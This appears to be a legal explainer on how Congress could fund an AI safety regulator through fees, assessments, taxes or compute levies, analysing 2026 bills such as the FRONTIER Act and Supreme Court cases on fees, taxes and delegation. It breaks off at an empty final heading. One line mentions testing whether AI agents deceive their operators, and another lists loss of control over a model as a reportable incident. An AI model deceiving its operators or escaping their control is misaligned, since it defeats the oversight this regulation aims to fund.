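# Funding AI safety regulators through industry fees and compute levies: the legal limits

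## What has to be paid for, and the ways to pay

An AI oversight body is a public office that checks whether the companies building the most capable AI systems are controlling the dangers of those systems. The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests AI models, but neither institute can order a company to do anything. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several plans for federal oversight with legal powers. An office with such powers needs staff, computers and lawyers. The money can come from general taxation, fees from the companies it supervises, or a levy on the computing power used to develop AI.

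American law treats these funding sources differently. Congress can impose a charge as a tax that an agency could not lawfully set on its own as a fee. An agency can also lawfully collect money that it has no authority to spend. A drafter therefore needs to know what the money is for before choosing its source.

### The work

An oversight body's main costs come from writing rules, taking in incident reports, inspecting companies and testing models. The fullest federal list of these duties is in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of overseeing developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

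The first expense is writing the rules. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations: minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, licensing terms for private verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to create new duties. Federal agencies have to propose such rules in public and respond to comments, so the cost is mostly lawyers and technical staff. The cost continues after publication because the bill calls for a yearly review of the framework rules and a review every two years of the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers.

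Incident reports probably cost less per item, but they arrive continually. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or a loss of control over the model. Large developers would also submit quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Under Secretary must review every report developers file and limit access to people with a specific need to see it. That requires a secure system and staff who can read technical reports quickly.

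The budget for inspection and testing could be almost any size, because the work can go to government staff or to private firms. The FRONTIER Act would give most of it to private firms. Large developers would pay an outside auditor every year, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" that reports at least every six months. The government would license and oversee the verifiers, and order extra reviews when something goes wrong.

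Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants more government testing than that. Her framework calls for "continuous" testing by both the government and third parties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide suggested that government experts test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, and that outside testers check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

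Some costs are hard to budget for. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days. The Secretary would carry the burden of proof, and the developer could afterwards sue in federal court in Washington. An office might go three years without such a case and then spend a large part of its legal budget on one.

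These jobs also differ in how easily their costs can be traced to a particular company. The cost of testing a model is clearly caused by the company that built it, but a rule on safety frameworks binds every developer and mainly protects people who are not developers. Much of the law on charges depends on this difference.

### Four sources of money

Most federal agencies are funded by appropriations, which are laws that authorise the government to spend public money from a named source for stated purposes. Congress has to renew most of them every year. A regulator funded this way does not depend on the companies it oversees for money, but Congress can cut or delay its funding for reasons that have nothing to do with its work. H.R. 8516, a bill to put the American AI institute into law, would make even the duty to set up the institute "subject to the availability of appropriations", according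 to the text on the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor.

Companies can also contribute voluntarily, in cash or in kind. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their models, which was valuable to an office with a small budget. Gifts are quick because nobody has to pass a tax or agree on a rate, although an agency generally needs permission from Congress to accept them. But a company with something to hide can decline, and a donor who can stop at any time has leverage over the regulator. That leverage can lead to capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's.

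Regulators can also be funded by compulsory charges on the industry. A *fee* is a charge tied to a service, a benefit or a regulatory cost that the payer receives or causes, such as the charge a drug company pays when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews its application. An *assessment* is a recurring charge that divides a regulator's costs among the firms it supervises. Bank regulators charge assessments, and New York's 2026 law imposes them on large AI developers. Under *cost recovery*, the regulator sets either kind of charge to raise what it spends and no more. A *self-funded regulator* is funded by charges or other standing revenue instead of annual appropriations from Congress.

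Income from charges can grow with the regulator's work, and the firms that create the work pay for it. But AI has so few of these firms that a regulator could lose a third of its income if one developer merged, moved abroad or won a lawsuit over the charge. A bank regulator with thousands of payers loses little when one leaves.

A *tax* is a compulsory charge that raises revenue for public purposes, whether or not the payer gets anything in return. It can raise more than the regulator costs, and Congress need not show that each payer caused a matching expense. But Congress has to enact it, and the regulator receives none of the revenue unless an appropriation provides for it.

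A *compute levy* is a charge based on computing power, such as chips sold, chip-hours rented or operations used in training. Legally, it may be a fee or a tax depending on how Congress writes it, so it is not a fifth source of funding.

A private body can also collect the money. Stockbrokers pay FINRA, a *self-regulatory organisation*, which is a private, member-funded body that polices its industry under a government agency's supervision. There is a plan for a similar body for AI.

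Two of these terms are easy to misread in the current federal drafts. In the FRONTIER Act, an "assessment" is a verifier's safety review, not a charge. The bill defines a "large frontier developer" as a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, whereas New York uses the same phrase for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in a single year. Copying a fee clause from one law into the other could therefore lead to the wrong companies being billed.

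### What the existing institutes live on

Both national institutes are funded from general taxation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had about £66 million a year in 2025, several times as much.

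The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as under-resourced and short of talent, and mentions that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left. That is one writer's judgement, but $10 million would not hire many people at the salaries AI companies pay.

In late June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to write the American institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and lawmakers were looking to authorise funding for it. The committee's text for H.R. 9363 (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

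### The federal proposals of 2026

The clearest figure for federal oversight comes from Obernolte's June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since replaced. The LessWrong post reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, allowed pay above the normal federal scale for technical experts, and given wider powers to charge fees. Licensed verifiers would have sent their audits to CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

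The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later without the $100 million or any mention of CAISI. It contains one fee, which the Under Secretary must collect from large frontier developers in an amount "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection covers only registration. Each company files a yearly statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. This work would probably need only a few clerks. The fee does not cover writing the rules, reading the incident reports or licensing the verifiers, and the bill authorises no appropriation for those tasks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention the fee.

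Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it has paid this small fee. Yet the specific penalty for late payment is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, which would have little effect on the biggest companies. The Act also does not specify how to divide the fee among the companies or whether the office may keep the money.

The LessWrong post concludes that the bill would create an "unprepared, underpowered office". That seems right based on the July text, with one qualification, which the post partly acknowledges. The sponsors will have to fund the office somehow, and Congress can appropriate money for it without a prior authorisation. Money for the NIST institute would not solve the problem, because the duties now belong to a different office.

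On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The updated bill may not include the July fee clause.

The other proposals are even less specific. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power over dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not mention funding. It includes civil penalties, but these are a poor source of revenue because they disappear when companies comply. Cantwell's six points have no legislative text. Roll Call's account of them mentions funding for worker training but not who would pay for the testing.

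In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the senators had published no text by mid-September, and the main fight was over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". The choice also affects who pays, because government testers need a public budget, while private testers can bill developers directly.

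None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then take over the majority (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026). A funding clause written now would therefore most likely go into a 2027 bill.

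### Five constitutional limits

Whatever Congress decides to charge, the Constitution limits how it can do so:

- Taxing power: only Congress can lay a tax, and excises must be uniform across the country.
- Delegation, meaning that Congress hands an agency the power to decide something, here the size or spread of a charge: Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the decision.
- Appropriations: no money leaves the Treasury unless a law appropriates it.
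- Appointments: officials with significant federal power need an appointment by the President with the Senate's consent or, for lesser officers, by the President alone, a court or a department head.
- Speech: the First Amendment restricts charges that single out speakers or make companies fund speech they oppose.

The FRONTIER Act already raises the appointments issue. Its Under Secretary would set the fee and write the rules, but would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce alone. Every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs Senate confirmation, as the LessWrong post points out.

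### The example office

Legal tests for charges are hard to follow without numbers, so the later sections apply them to an invented federal office. It costs $120 million a year, somewhat more than the June draft would have authorised. It reviews 12 models a year and oversees six developers with these yearly revenues:

| Developer | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| A | $60 billion |
| B | $50 billion |
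| C | $30 billion |
| D | $10 billion |
| E | $5 billion |
| F | $1 billion |

Together the six take in $156 billion, so paying for the whole office would cost them about 77 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. Dividing the $120 million budget by the 12 reviews gives $10 million a review. A review need not cost that much, because the budget also pays for writing rules, handling incident reports and inspecting companies.

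## Decide whether the charge is a fee or a tax

If an AI office's only fee covers registration, as in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it might try to bill developers for its other work under federal agencies' general power to charge fees. That power covers much less of that work than its wording suggests, because in 1974 the Supreme Court read it as a power to charge for services, not to tax.

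### The general power to charge

The power to charge fees comes from the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, now 31 U.S.C. § 9701. Agency heads set the charges by regulation, and each charge must be fair. FindLaw's *Fees and charges for Government services and things of value* lists the four things an agency may base a charge on: the cost to the government, the value to the recipient, the "public policy or interest served", and other relevant facts. If another law forbids a charge or sets out how to calculate it, that law still governs.

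"Public policy or interest served" is a broad phrase, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on the Act to make cable television companies pay for their own regulation. It calculated that regulating cable cost $1,145,400 a year, then set an annual fee of 30 cents per subscriber, which would raise almost exactly that amount. The fee was about 0.5% of a typical company's subscription income. Congress seemed to approve, since a conference committee had written that FCC fees should "fully support all its activities".

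The cable companies' trade association challenged the fee and won by five votes to two in the Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that Congress can tax people according to what they can afford and give them nothing in return. A fee, he wrote, is charged for a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence to practise medicine or run a broadcasting station, and the payer gets a benefit that other people do not share. Douglas did not believe that Congress had given an agency its taxing power in such general words, so he limited the charge to "value to the recipient". He rejected the FCC's calculation because some of the money spent on regulating cable must have benefited the public, unless the whole scheme was a failure, and the companies could not owe a fee for that part.

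The Court read the Act narrowly to avoid deciding whether Congress could have given the FCC a wider power. The conference committee's sentence was not enough to uphold the fee, so a drafter who wants full cost recovery should put it in the statute rather than in a committee report.

The charge in the companion case, the Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Co.* (1974), is closer to what an AI office would want to impose. The Federal Power Commission regulated electricity and gas companies. It charged filing fees, which nobody challenged, and each year it divided its remaining costs among the companies. Electric utilities paid in proportion to their wholesale sales, for a total of $5 million, or 0.024% of their gross revenue. The Commission argued that its regulation had made both industries more stable and helped them raise capital. The Court rejected the charge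 because some of the companies had neither asked for a service that year nor received one.

The Court took its test from a 1959 budget circular. An agency may charge "each identifiable recipient for a measurable unit or amount of Government service" that gives the recipient a special benefit. It may not charge when the service mainly benefits the general public and any other beneficiaries are hard to identify.

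This leaves an AI office more room to charge fees than it first appears. The circular counts safety inspections of craft as a special benefit because they assure public confidence in the business. A government test of an AI model before release does much the same for its developer. The Court also thought an agency could charge companies for a new accounting system that it imposed on them and that none of them had applied for, provided the system benefited them. An AI office could try that argument for a standard safety framework, though a developer who found the framework a burden could easily reply that it brought no benefit.

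Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, complained that his colleagues were drawing "metaphysical distinctions" between fees and taxes. He thought the only question was whether Congress had authorised the charges. He agreed that Congress had not authorised the assessments on the power companies, but he had no doubt that it could.

### Five questions that separate a fee from a tax

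There is no official checklist, but the decisions keep coming back to the same facts about a charge:

- Who imposes it? Congress can levy a tax. An agency can only collect what Congress has let it collect.
- Who pays? A fee falls on someone who applied for something or received a particular service. A charge on every firm in an industry looks more like a tax, especially if the agency had no dealings with some of them that year.
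- What is it measured by? The cost or value of a service points to a fee. Income, sales or property points to a tax, because these measure ability to pay.
- Where does the money go? Money for the programme that serves or supervises the payer suggests a fee, and money for the government's general use suggests a tax.
- Does it bring in more than the service costs? A surplus is revenue, and raising revenue is "the defining feature of a tax", as Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

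The cable fee raised no more than the FCC spent on cable, but it still failed because the public got part of the benefit. Under the 1952 Act, then, recovering only the agency's costs helps a charge qualify as a fee but is not enough. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court acknowledged that the line between a fee and a tax can be unclear.

### Telling a tax from a penalty

A charge can also be a penalty, which is a punishment for breaking the law. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment, which for 2016 was 2.5% of household income with a minimum of $695. Congress called the payment a "penalty", but five justices upheld it as a tax.

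The Supreme Court looked at how the payment for going without health insurance worked and gave no weight to its name. The Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* lists the features that mattered. People made the payment with their income tax returns, and the money went into the general Treasury. The amount depended on factors such as taxable income and the number of dependants, and the payment raised at least some revenue. For many people it was far less than the price of insurance, so paying it could be a sensible choice. People who went without insurance and paid had not broken the law and faced no further consequence.

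The justices contrasted this with a "tax" on employers of children that the Court struck down in 1922. That charge came with a detailed code of conduct, and its size had little to do with how badly an employer broke the code. It applied only to employers who knew a child was under age, and the Labor Department could send inspectors.

An AI charge could count as either a tax or a penalty. A modest levy on all large training runs would resemble the insurance payment, since a company could pay it and carry on lawfully. A huge charge on companies that skip a required safety test, with the AI office's inspectors deciding who owes it, would resemble the child labour tax. The FRONTIER Act's charge of $10,000 a day for late payment is plainly a penalty, because it punishes a company for failing to do what the law requires.

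A finding that a charge is a penalty would matter less for AI companies than for people without insurance. Roberts concluded that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not let it order people to buy a product. AI developers are already in business, so Congress can regulate them under the commerce power and fine them for breaking its rules. A drafter who wants steady income should still keep penalties separate from funding.

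### Why Congress can choose and an agency cannot

Because Congress can both regulate commerce and tax, a charge it puts on AI developers can usually stand as a tax even if a court decides it is not really a fee. Congress recovered part of the cost of federal aviation programmes through a yearly registration tax on civil aircraft. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Massachusetts v. United States* (1978), even for an aircraft that a state owned.

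Congress cannot escape a constitutional restriction by renaming a charge, so calling a severe punishment a tax does not make it one. For an ordinary charge on a few large companies, though, the choice of name mainly affects which procedures apply.

An agency has no such fallback, because it has only the powers that Congress gave it. If its "fee" is a tax in substance, it needs a statute that delegates the power to tax, and general language about regulating an industry is not enough. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports. Six justices held in February 2026 that this did not include a power to tax imports. The Court noted that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The government conceded that the Securities and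 Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities trading, cannot tax it.

Three of the six also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear words before they find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. An AI office therefore could not successfully defend a charge by arguing that the sums were too small to raise a major question.

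Courts are now applying the decision to a charge that the government calls a fee. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for new H-1B visas, which let them hire skilled foreign workers. Twenty states sued, and Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts held that the charge was a tax (JURIST, *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*, 2026). Immigration law gave the president broad authority to restrict entry, but Sorokin found no sign that Congress had meant to delegate its taxing power (Bloomberg Government, *Congress’ Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee*). The Department of Homeland Security replied that a one-time application fee is not a tax, and that the president could impose it even if it were one (Bloomberg Government, *DHS Says Trump H-1B Fee Isn’t a Tax, Should Continue on Appeal*, 2026).

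Fortune (2025) reported that Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, had upheld the same fee in December 2025. According to the National Law Review, both rulings were on appeal in August 2026, and the government could not enforce the fee in the meantime. Sorokin's ruling is probably the better guide, because Howell decided her case before *Learning Resources*. An AI office would also start from a weaker position than the president, who could at least cite a broad power over who enters the country.

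### What turns on the answer

For a drafter in Congress the label has four main consequences:

| | Fee | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| What can authorise it? | The 1952 Act, for a specific service to an identifiable payer; a clause in the regulator's own statute for anything wider | Only an Act of Congress that imposes the tax or clearly delegates the power to set it |
| Must the bill start in the House? | No | Yes, if the money supports the government generally; no, if it pays for a particular programme |
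| Do the constitutional limits on taxes apply? | Not to a genuine fee | Yes: excises must be uniform, direct taxes apportioned among the states, and exports left untaxed |
| When can a payer sue? | Usually before paying | Usually after paying, for a refund, if Congress has called the charge a tax |

The Origination Clause requires "all Bills for raising Revenue" to begin in the House, but it applies to fewer charges than the word "revenue" suggests. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), a man convicted of two misdemeanours objected to paying $25 on each count into a fund for crime victims, arguing that the charge was a revenue measure that had begun in the Senate. The Supreme Court upheld the charge because a law that creates a programme and raises money for that programme is not a revenue bill. It had said the same in 1897 about a charge on banknotes that Congress called a tax. The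 payers need not benefit from the programme either, since the convicted criminals who paid into the victims' fund did not benefit from it.

Once the victims' fund passed a yearly cap, originally $100 million, the excess went to the general Treasury. This had happened once, with an excess of less than $10 million, and the $25 charges supplied only a small share of the fund. The majority treated these transfers as incidental. It left open what would happen if a programme had nothing to do with the people paying for it. A levy on AI developers that pays for AI oversight avoids that question, but a levy on them to pay for rural hospitals, for example, would be harder to defend.

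Justice John Paul Stevens thought the majority had reduced the Origination Clause to "a formal accounting requirement". Some scholars want courts to enforce it more strictly. The law review article *Origination and Original Meaning* objects to a 2018 law that let the Forest Service charge holders of communications permits to fund its own administration, and treats the charge as a tax. If courts adopted that view, a bill imposing a charge to fund an AI regulator would have to start in the House.

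The Origination Clause risk is easy to avoid. The FRONTIER Act began in the House, so it doesn't raise the problem. The Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating could raise it if the bill included a compute levy for the general Treasury. In that case, the sponsors could attach the levy to a revenue bill from the House, which the Senate may amend.

The constitutional limits on taxes would matter most for a levy on compute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) describes the taxing power as broad but subject to several express restrictions. A payer who can show that a supposed fee is a tax can invoke those restrictions.

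A new regulator needs its money while litigation goes on, so it matters whether payers can sue to block collection. The Anti-Injunction Act bars suits to stop the government from assessing or collecting "any tax", so a taxpayer ordinarily has to pay and then sue for a refund. The Act does not bar such suits over fees, and a court of appeals reviewed the cable companies' fee.

Congress's choice of words affects whether the Anti-Injunction Act requires people to pay a charge before challenging it in court. In NFIB, the Supreme Court allowed people to sue before paying because Congress had called the insurance payment a penalty, but then upheld the payment as a tax. The label matters under the Act because Congress wrote the Act and can decide what it covers. The pay-first rule applied even to the unconstitutional child labour charge because Congress had called it a tax. Congress can also call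 a charge a penalty and direct courts to treat it as a tax under the Act.

A drafter who wants the pay-first rule should use the word "tax" or adopt the rule expressly. If the example office split its budget among developers by revenue, an injunction for Developer A alone would hold up $46 million of its $120 million budget.

If Congress wrote a levy on imported chips as a customs duty, challenges to it would belong in the Court of International Trade. Two of the small businesses that challenged the emergency tariffs sued in an ordinary district court instead, and the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed even though it agreed with them about the tariffs.

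### Four charges for the example office

The office could charge for each of its 12 yearly reviews. Both the payer and the service would be easy to identify. If a developer has to apply for the review before releasing a model, the charge looks like a licence fee. Even without an application, the review is fairly comparable to the safety inspections in the budget circular. The 1952 Act could probably support this charge without any new law.

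The difficulty is the price of $10 million a review, which would also make developers pay for rule-writing and incident reports. *National Cable* forbids an agency to pass on the whole cost of supervision that way. If a review actually cost $4 million, the office could collect about $48 million a year and would need another source for the remaining $72 million.

A pro rata share of the office's costs would close the gap. Developer F's share, at 77 cents per $1,000 of revenue, would be about $770,000. This is nearly the same charge the Court rejected in *New England Power*. It falls on the whole industry and is based on sales, and F would owe it even in a year with no model submissions or inspections. The office cannot impose it under the 1952 Act, however small the amount.

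If Congress enacts the same charge, the objection that the agency lacked authority disappears. Congress could call the charge an assessment, and it would probably be valid whether a court described it as a fee for the cost of regulating the payers or as a tax. Because the money pays for a particular programme, the bill could start in either chamber under *Munoz-Flores*.

The third charge is 1% of each developer's spending on compute, paid to the office. It would match the office's budget only if the six developers together spent exactly $12 billion a year on compute. With $156 billion in combined revenue, they would probably spend far more. If they spent half their revenue on compute, the charge would raise $780 million, six and a half times what the office costs.

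No service the office provides accounts for that figure, and spending on chips and data centres does not measure the value of any such service. The charge is a tax in substance, and only Congress can impose it. Paying the money to the office only partly resolves the Origination Clause problem. If the unused $660 million went to the Treasury each year, that revenue would not be incidental, so the bill should start in the House. Congress could instead require the office to lower the rate each year until the charge raised no more than the office's budget, which would make it an assessment based on compute.

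Finally, Congress could send the same 1% straight to the general Treasury. The charge would then be a tax by almost any test, because developers would get no specific benefit in return and the money would support the government as a whole. The bill would have to start in the House, and the Constitution's taxing clauses would apply. If the statute used the word "tax", developers would ordinarily have to pay before they could sue.

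## Write the power to charge so that it survives a delegation challenge

Each developer's charge from the example office would change every year with the developer's revenue and the office's budget. Congress will not pass a law each year to set six charges, so it has to let the Director set them. A developer can then challenge its charge in two ways. It can argue that Congress never gave the office the power to charge. Importers defeated the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources* with this kind of argument. Or it can argue that Congress gave the power with so little guidance that the Director is making law, which the Constitution reserves to Congress. This second argument, called nondelegation, has almost always failed in the Supreme Court.

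### From barium dioxide to pipelines

Congress may delegate a decision if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. That test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute over a tariff on barium dioxide. Congress had set the duty at four cents a pound and let the president raise or lower it by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad. The company that sued argued that Congress has less freedom to delegate when it is taxing. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that argument.

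The Court asks whether Congress made clear the policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. Congress must give more guidance when the power reaches the whole economy than when it covers a technical detail. The Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain shipments of oil without any criterion, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries. The Court has upheld instructions as loose as setting "just and reasonable" rates.

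The closest precedent for an AI office is the Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989), because the charge at issue paid for a federal safety regulator. In 1986 Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to recover the cost of two pipeline safety programmes, about $7.8 million that year, from pipeline operators. The industry's main trade associations agreed that miles of pipe were the most reasonable measure. The department charged $23.99 a mile for gas and $6.41 a mile for hazardous liquids, and exempted the smallest operators because collecting from them would have cost more than they owed. Mid-America Pipeline paid its $53,023.52 bill under protest and sued. A district court struck down the fees, holding that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its taxing power.

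The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the case was easy under the ordinary test, because Congress had limited the Secretary in several ways:

- Only operators covered by the two pipeline safety Acts had to pay.
- The money could pay only for administering those Acts.
- The fees had to bear a reasonable relationship to miles, revenue or "volume-miles" (the amount carried times the distance), and the Secretary could not set them case by case.
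- Total fees for a year could not exceed 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the programmes, so the Secretary could not use the fees to enlarge the budget.

Mid-America mainly argued that the fees were taxes and that Congress must give much stricter guidelines when it delegates its taxing power. O'Connor found nothing in the Constitution's text or in the practice of Congress to support a stricter test, so she did not need to decide whether the charge was a fee or a tax. At oral argument, a justice had also doubted that it was a fee, observing that a camper who pays to stay in a national park gets something for the money, but pipeline operators "aren't asking for safety controls". The government's lawyer agreed, and the government still won. An AI developer could make the same complaint about safety rules it never wanted, but the complaint would also fail in a delegation challenge.

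O'Connor also explained that the 1974 decisions on cable and power company fees require only a clear statement from Congress that it wants regulated companies to pay for work that benefits the public. Congress had done that for pipelines by ordering fees that covered the programmes' total costs.

The argument over how to divide the fees continued after the decision. About a third of the comments on the 1987 fees had objected to basing them on mileage. In 1996 Congress ordered a study of fees based on mileage alone, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The current law, *User fees* in the U.S. Code, still lets the Secretary use the same three measures.

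### Why the Court refused to require a number

Congress had capped the pipeline fees in *Skinner*, so challengers could still argue that an uncapped charge was different. Opponents of a charge on phone companies made that argument to the Supreme Court in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Since 1996 Congress has required phone carriers to contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap, and told the FCC to collect what is "sufficient".

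The example AI office would calculate its charge the way the FCC does. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, and every carrier pays the resulting percentage of its own revenue. The AI office's percentage would be about 0.08%. The FCC's was 25.2% at the start of 2022 and nearly 37% by 2025, partly because revenue from long-distance calls had shrunk. A carrier, several consumers and the nonprofit Consumers' Research asked the FCC to set the percentage at zero, then went to court. The federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them, partly because a private company helps with the projections.

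On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The challengers wanted the Court to require Congress to set a dollar cap, a fixed rate or something equivalent in any law that raises revenue. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the Court had already refused to create a special rule for such laws in *J. W. Hampton* and *Skinner*. She added that the new rule would endanger the laws that fund bank regulators. Congress set no number for the Federal Reserve Board, which collects an assessment "sufficient to pay its estimated expenses", or for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and charges what it considers "necessary or appropriate" to do its work.

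Kagan also thought a numerical cap could be worthless. The challengers would have had to accept a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, even though the agency could then charge almost whatever it liked. A law that restricted the agency tightly could still fail their test if it didn't set a number.

At oral argument the challengers tried to exempt the bank regulators from their rule by limiting it to taxes and calling the banks' payments fees. Kagan rejected this too. *Skinner* had already made the label irrelevant to delegation, and the challengers offered no reason why it should matter. The distinction is also hard to apply. Banks pay the OCC to keep their charters, which looks like a fee, but the money supports regulation that benefits everyone, which looks like a tax. The challengers' own lawyer called that charge "kind of on the line". A court would have the same trouble classifying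 an assessment on AI developers, but it could decide a delegation challenge without doing so. The label would still affect whether the bill must start in the House and when a developer can sue.

That left the ordinary test, and the outcome depended on the meaning of the word "sufficient". The challengers read it as setting only a minimum, which let the FCC collect as much as it liked. Kagan read it as setting a maximum too, since an agency that raises twice what it needs has raised too much. If you ask a friend to order enough food for five people and 500 pizzas arrive, she wrote, he has not followed instructions. Small errors are harmless because the FCC corrects them in the next quarter's bill.

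A ceiling of this kind limits the charge only to the extent that the statute limits the programme the money pays for. If the FCC could define universal service however it wished, any amount could count as "sufficient". Kagan found that the statute set enough limits, because Congress had named the beneficiaries and the FCC could subsidise only services that were essential, affordable and already used by most households.

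Justice Neil Gorsuch replied in dissent that Congress had told the FCC only to "consider" some of those criteria, and that for nearly two decades the FCC had said a service need not meet all of them. His reading of "consider" is more natural. The majority upheld the charge by treating each criterion as mandatory, which made the law narrower than the version the FCC had been applying. The majority also declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, because the challengers had made no separate argument about them.

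Drafters should therefore write both the fee clause and the office's list of duties carefully. The duties in the FRONTIER Act, such as writing framework rules, reviewing incident reports and licensing verifiers, are probably specific enough to give "sufficient" a meaning. A power to fund "other activities that promote safe AI" is too vague, and Congress should pay for such activities from a different source.

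### What the other justices would change

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, would have struck down the phone charge. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. He accepted that a cap on the total might be enough, but doubted that a $50 trillion cap on income tax would be. He thought even an absurdly high cap would have some value, because members of Congress would have to defend it to voters.

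Gorsuch's dissent threatens an AI assessment less than it first seems to, because he exempts fees and defines them broadly. In his view, a fee pays for a service to the payer or for a cost that the payer imposes, so the government cannot collect more than it needs to offset that cost or benefit. He treats the charges on national banks as fees because they cover the OCC's cost of supervising banks, even though no bank pays for a specific transaction. Companies that build frontier models create a need for supervision in much the same way.

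In his dissent in FCC v. Consumers' Research, Justice Gorsuch called the phone charge a tax because it takes money from carriers and gives it to libraries, schools and others. By that reasoning, an AI assessment that paid for worker training or university computing grants would also look like a tax. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, thought his distinction between taxes and fees was unworkable, because the carriers' money also pays for programmes that Congress told the FCC to run. The three dissenters would probably accept an AI assessment limited to supervision, but a challenger could still argue that part of the office's work serves the public and not the payers.

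Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in full but wrote separately about independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot fire at will. He thinks delegations to them raise a serious constitutional problem because no elected official answers for their decisions. He suggested either letting the president remove those officials or applying a stricter delegation test to their agencies, perhaps by making them submit rules to Congress for approval. The FCC avoided the problem because no statute protects its commissioners from removal. An AI office inside the Commerce Department would avoid it too, if the president or the Secretary could remove its head. The majority did not need Kavanaugh's vote, but a drafter has little reason to give challengers this argument.

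Thomas's position is harder to predict. By Gorsuch's account, Thomas argued in *Learning Resources*, eight months later, that Congress may hand most of its powers, including the power over tariffs, to the president without limit. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026), Thomas also suggested that the nondelegation doctrine rests as much on due process as on Congress's exclusive right to legislate. A compulsory payment by American companies might therefore worry him more than a tariff does.

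### Why a power to regulate is not enough

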